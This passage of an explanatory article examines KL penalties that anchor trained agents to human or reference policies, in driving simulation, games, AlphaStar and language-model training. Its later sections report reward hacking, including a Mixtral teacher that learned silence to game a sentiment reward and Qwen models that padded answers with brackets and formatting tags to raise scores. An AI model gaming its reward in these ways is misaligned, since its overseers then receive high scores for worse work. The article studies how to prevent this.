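The other experiment used the 200 test scenes in which the most paths crossed, with ten runs of each. Against replayed traffic, the 30-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. Against rule-based drivers that slow down for the car ahead, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%, which could be chance. The anchored policy also no longer had a lead over imitation in these scenes, since SMART with 52 days of data caused collisions in 2.7% of replayed runs.

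SMART also did better on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, scoring 0.755, compared with 0.725 for the anchored policy and 0.680 for the unanchored one. Nobody has tested the anchored policies on a road, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over.

### What a fixed anchor costs in a two-player game

In the example with two drivers, the anchor barely reduced performance because human behaviour was already one of the best solutions. In a two-player zero-sum game, human habits are usually weaknesses, and a fixed anchor preserves some of them.

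In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Suppose that humans in either role choose heads 80% of the time, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and both players train with a policy-first penalty toward this habit. With λ = 1, the first player ends up choosing heads 82% of the time. An opponent who notices this can win 82% of the games by always choosing tails.

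As in the Stratego programs, designers can return to the original equilibrium by phasing out the penalty or by moving the anchor to the players' current strategies. The table shows how often the first player chooses heads when both players train to the new equilibrium in every round.

| Round | Fixed anchor, λ = 1 | λ falls tenfold each round | Anchor moves each round, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
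| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 82% | 54% | 70% |
| 3 | 82% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 82% | 50% | 42% |
| 8 | 82% | 50% | 52% |
| 12 | 82% | 50% | 49% |

With a moving anchor, the players overshoot and then spiral in toward 50%.

The general results agree with the example. Jacob and colleagues prove that their search's average strategy is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could gain at most an amount proportional to λ by deviating. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the players could gain ε in total by exploiting the fixed anchor strategies, the KL-regularised equilibrium is at most ε/λ nats from those strategies, summed over both players. When the anchor is already an equilibrium, ε is zero and the penalty does no harm. The harm from a fixed anchor therefore depends on how exploitable the humans it imitates are, as well as on λ.

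A moving anchor can still fail if the players take small steps instead of training to equilibrium in each round. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Two-Player Games*, study players who update once at a time, with a KL penalty of weight β toward their own current policy and an entropy bonus of weight α. For matching pennies, their condition for settling down is

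α(α + 2β) > 1

With β = 1, an entropy weight of 0.5 gives 1.25 and the players converge, while a weight of 0.3 gives 0.69 and they circle indefinitely. But the entropy bonus is a fixed pull toward random play, so it too has to fade in games whose equilibrium isn't uniform.

A fixed anchor has a statistical advantage when the agent can learn only from recorded games. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recorded games, compared with 1/√n in earlier results without an anchor. A hundred times more data therefore reduces the error by a factor of 100 instead of 10. But they measure the error from the equilibrium shifted by the anchor, so the agent gets more quickly to a strategy that may be exploitable. They also point out that a policy-first penalty keeps unusual actions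 rare, which protects the agent from overrating actions that the data barely covers.

Fading or moving the anchor makes sense if an agent only has to win, but an agent that has to work with people would lose the only thing tying it to their conventions. DNVI started from human play but had no fixed anchor after that, and its predictions of human moves got steadily worse as it trained.

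## What a human anchor constrains and what it leaves open

AlphaStar's interface gave it two advantages over human players. It could target exact points on the map outside its camera view and select any set of units anywhere, while a person has to rely on groups set up in advance. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent doesn't seem to exploit these abilities "because of the human prior".

This is plausible. One precise click outside the camera view probably changes the chance of winning very little, so even a weak pull toward human habits could outweigh the gain. But the only support Vinyals and colleagues offer is a statement by the professional player TLO, who was part of their team. He found the agent's control excellent but not superhuman, and attributed the change since the January 2019 matches to the limits DeepMind had added. He didn't mention human data. The January agent had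 also started from human replays, and it still acted faster than professionals in short bursts. Vinyals and colleagues report no experiment testing whether agents without the KL penalty used the extra abilities more.

*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* makes the opposite complaint, that using so much human data leaves the agent more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. It doesn't test its claim with an experiment either, but AlphaStar's ratings and the armies it built provide some evidence.

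The final agents were rated 2,101 to 2,668 MMR above the supervised agents they started from. By Blizzard's formula, the supervised agent would win about one game in 9,000 at even the smallest of these gaps. The anchor therefore didn't keep AlphaStar near the level of the policy it was anchored to. However, the final ratings of 5,835 to 6,275 are close to the level of the best players in the replays, so AlphaStar could have reached that level by playing known strategies better.

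Vinyals and colleagues also found that the mix of units changed during league training, so the penalty didn't fix the agents' choice of army. This is weak evidence of new strategies, though, because the supervised agent could already build every unit, and the new mix may only be a switch from one human strategy to another. Wang and colleagues' Terran agent is a better counterexample, because it trained with the same kind of penalty and still used an unusual Viking strategy. The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. AlphaStar might still have found more new strategies with a weaker anchor, but nobody has published that test.

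### A rare behaviour needs little divergence

Suppose human players do something in 0.1% of their games, and an agent does it in half of its games but otherwise plays exactly like them. With the policy first, the divergence is

KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) = 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats per game

Over a game of 1,250 decisions, that averages 0.0022 nats per decision. The table gives other frequencies. The values in its last column hold if the agent makes the choice at a single decision that comes up in every game.

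| Share of the agent's games | KL(agent ‖ human) per game | Average per decision | KL(human ‖ agent) per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.00001 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 0.0022 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 6.91 | 0.0055 | infinite |

Making the behaviour much rarer among humans adds little to the KL divergence required. If humans do it in one game in a million, an agent that does it in half of its games must diverge from human play by at least 6.2 nats.

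Harmless changes can increase the divergence more. If humans are evenly split between two equally good places for a building and the agent picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Eight such preferences per game add up to 2.9 nats, which is more than the divergence from the rare behaviour occurring in half of all games. A small average KL therefore doesn't rule out a rare behaviour with serious consequences, and a designer worried about one has to measure it directly.

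At the policy-first optimum, the penalty means that the agent chooses the rare option half the time only if it is worth 6.9λ more than the alternative. An anchor therefore suppresses unusual habits that gain little, which may include AlphaStar's off-camera clicks, but is poor at suppressing unusual plans that gain a lot.

### Where the anchor itself is unreliable

These figures assume that the anchor matches human frequencies. An anchor cloned from replays does so only where it has enough data. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a formula for a simple case in which the program can list every situation and action. The clone's probability for an action is

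(times humans took the action there + 1) / (times humans were there + number of actions)

With 300 possible actions, an action that humans never took in 10,000 visits to a situation gets a probability of 0.01%. In a situation that no human ever reached, every action gets 0.33%, even a senseless one. AlphaStar's network would extrapolate instead, which probably works better but comes with no guarantee. The paper also proves that the divergence from the expert to the clone shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of recorded games. That result is an average over the expert's own games, so it is weak evidence about positions that only the learner reaches.

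Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that small divergences from a clone don't add up to a small divergence from the person. Suppose a person never does a certain thing, the clone does it 0.1% of the time because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out, and the agent does it half the time:

- KL(person ‖ clone) = 0.001 nats
- KL(agent ‖ clone) = 2.76 nats
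- KL(agent ‖ person) = infinite

The clone imitates the person very well by the usual measure, and the agent is fairly close to the clone, but the agent regularly does something the person would never do.

The problem is worse for agents that learn only from recorded games. Chen and Zhang (2026) prove in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* that a KL anchor can help players learn efficiently from recorded data. Their guarantee requires data on every way one player might depart from the reference policy while the others follow it. AlphaStar could try unusual actions itself, but this didn't improve its anchor.

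Even where the clone is accurate, it copies human faults. Training against the KL penalty mostly removes the serious ones, but minor ones survive. Suppose human players make a mistake in 20% of games that lowers their win rate by 2.5 percentage points. With λ = 0.05, the agent still makes it in 11% of games if the anchor comes first in the KL divergence, and in 8% if the policy comes first. If the mistake instead lowers the win rate by 25 points, the figures fall to 1.8% and 0.001%.

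### The same penalty in language models

Developers of language models also use imitation followed by reinforcement learning. They first train a model to imitate text, usually including examples of good answers, and then train it to earn a reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is often the model from the imitation stage, and β is the weight written as λ for AlphaStar. The training program uses the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's own answers to estimate the divergence.

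The penalty has a different purpose in language model training. AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game, which measured what DeepMind wanted. A language model's reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Its predictions are most reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on. A policy that only maximises the predicted score may find bad answers that score well, a problem known as reward hacking. The penalty is supposed to keep the policy producing answers that the reward model can score accurately.

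### Two arguments from 2024

Cohen and colleagues argue that anchoring to an imitator won't reliably prevent this in a very capable agent. Their proof uses an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each program that describes the humans well, another fits the data equally well because it behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on maximises the reward.

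If the second program is Δ bits longer than the first, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times as much weight. An agent can follow the second program after the event for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of about Δ ln 2 nats, or about 14 nats if the program is 20 bits longer. More human data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

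They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another learned to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The teacher had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the original model per 256-token conversation, instead of a weighted penalty.

With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, the original model itself predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore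 advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

A budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations. They doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged the original teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

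The experiment shows that a fairly tight limit can permit a large change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because real networks aren't ideal imitators, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test the theory directly. Silence is a simple strategy, but the experiment also doesn't show that strategies with very high rewards tend to be simple, which the theory depends on.

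As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator that considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of these models is correct, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. When they wrote, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator.

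Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a problem can arise even with a perfect anchor if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than exponentially. A policy can then get a huge average reward by occasionally producing an answer that the reward model vastly overrates.

The next table gives an example in which the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t² (heavy tail) or e^(−t) (light tail). The trained policy produces such answers with probability 10/t, which raises the average reward by at least 10.

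| Score t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence falls toward zero as the answers become more extreme, so no KL limit caps the reward. If the high scores are errors, the policy gets a very high reward without giving better answers. With a light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats.

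Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. A search for overrated answers found some, but the reference model was so unlikely to produce them that using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. The researchers also note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, so the heavy-tail argument doesn't apply to AlphaStar, whose win/loss reward could never exceed 1. But light tails don't guarantee safety, because Kwa and colleagues' proof that a KL penalty then works also requires errors that are independent of an answer's true quality. They think real reward models violate this condition.

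*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead uses the Rényi divergence as the penalty, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. One version is ln Σ P(a)²/Q(a), where P is the policy and Q the reference. In the heavy-tailed example it is 4.6 nats in every row, so the penalty no longer falls almost to zero for extreme answers. The paper proves that limiting this kind of divergence caps the reward for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, but none as heavy as 1/t².

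### Dropping the penalty

In 2025, many developers stopped using the KL penalty when training models on mathematics or programming. A program can often check the answers to these problems, so there is no reward model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), an influential method of this kind, gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, and has no KL term. It argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025) and others followed it in removing the term. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo also left it out, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

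Results from models that reason about images are mixed. *APO* (2025) found that a model without the penalty learned faster and did better on a reasoning test at most points in training, but worse on general tests, which suggests it was forgetting other skills. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. Such a small weight hardly limits what the model can eventually learn, so its benefit probably came from steadier training, as it may have in AlphaStar.

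An average divergence also shows little about what such training changed. *FIPO* (2026) cites 2025 analyses that found that reinforcement learning changes a model's choices at only a few critical tokens, and that KL divergence is a poor way to locate them.

### Resetting the reference

Other developers keep the penalty but update the anchor during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on, and the model almost stopped improving. So the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same when training a model to give shorter answers, so that it doesn't suddenly learn to stop before it has finished reasoning.

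Resetting the reference policy turns the anchor into a trust region. Each round multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(reward/β), so after i rounds the best policy is the same as with the original reference and a weight of β/i. By this formula, resets should achieve nothing that a weaker penalty couldn't. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts, then used a second reward model to compare the results with reference summaries.

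| Model | Fixed reference, summaries preferred | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 62% | 78% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 83% | 82% |

For the smallest Pythia model, none of the range of weights tried for the fixed reference did as well as resets. So the path that training takes seems to matter, as well as which policy is best under the formula.

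Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain one way a fixed anchor can fail. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a slightly worse one (reward 0.9) 70% of the time, and a worthless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.73. The force from the reward on each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage:

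- Best answer: 0.1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.027
- Slightly worse answer: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.73) = 0.119

The common answer gains probability faster, so the best answer becomes rarer at first, even as the average reward rises. Huang and colleagues prove that the best answer can become exponentially rare, and that training may then need exponentially many steps to recover. Any fixed policy-first penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal performance pulls the policy back strongly only after most of this decline has happened. With resets, developers can use a much stronger penalty, because each round needs only a small improvement.

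Their theorem describes a worst case, and it doesn't cover AlphaStar if DeepMind put the anchor first, since that order keeps pulling the policy back toward options that have become rare. *ARMOR* (2026) makes the related criticism that the policy-first penalty doesn't punish language models for losing good answers. In its experiments with a mathematics model, anchoring to the original model quickly worsened performance, so the researchers instead anchored to the best version found during training.

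### Does the penalty reduce reward hacking?

A KL penalty often helps when the reward is easy to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. When the reward model was trained to give low scores where it might be wrong, the policy did better without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty partly compensates for a poor reward, and that improving the reward can make the penalty unnecessary.

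Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics problems, comparing a reward that is hard to exploit with one that is easy to exploit. For one reward, a program checked the answer and its format. For the other, a small language model with access to the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test problems the models actually solved. The last column is for gradient regularisation, which discourages solutions where a small change to the network's weights would sharply change the reward.

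| Reward in training | Billions of weights | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | 0.5 | 3% | 52% | 44% | 56% |
| Program | 1.5 | 38% | 73% | 72% | 76% |
| Language model | 0.5 | 3% | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Language model | 1.5 | 38% | 2% | 56% | 68% |

When a language model did the scoring, the larger model almost stopped solving problems without a KL penalty. Models in this setting learned to raise their scores by adding extra brackets and formatting tags. The penalty prevented the collapse, though gradient regularisation worked better. For the smaller model, the penalty's 3-point gain is within the variation between runs. When a program checked the answers, the penalty reduced that model's performance by 8 points, which is consistent with the decision to drop it for such tasks. These experiments used small models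 and one set of problems, so the effects may differ in size for larger systems.

The formula for the best policy shows why the penalty can't remove reward hacking altogether. As *GARDO* (2025) points out for models that generate images, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the reward alone determines which one the trained model prefers. If the reward ranks those two incorrectly, the penalty doesn't correct the error.

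*Wrong the Same Way* (Li and Pandey, 2026) applies the same formula to a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers, 5% wrong answers that the checker accepts, and 75% that it rejects. Training multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy gives 38% correct answers and 9.5% accepted wrong ones. With β = 0.2, it gives 78% and 19.6%. The penalty weight therefore changes how many answers the checker accepts, but a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong in both cases, as they were before training.

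Actual training can depart from this result because one network handles all the questions, so what it learns on one affects the others. Li and Pandey found that a wrong answer accepted on most questions tends to spread further than the formula predicts, while one accepted on only a few tends to become rarer. The size of the training steps also affected whether such a wrong answer ended up more or less common than in the original model.
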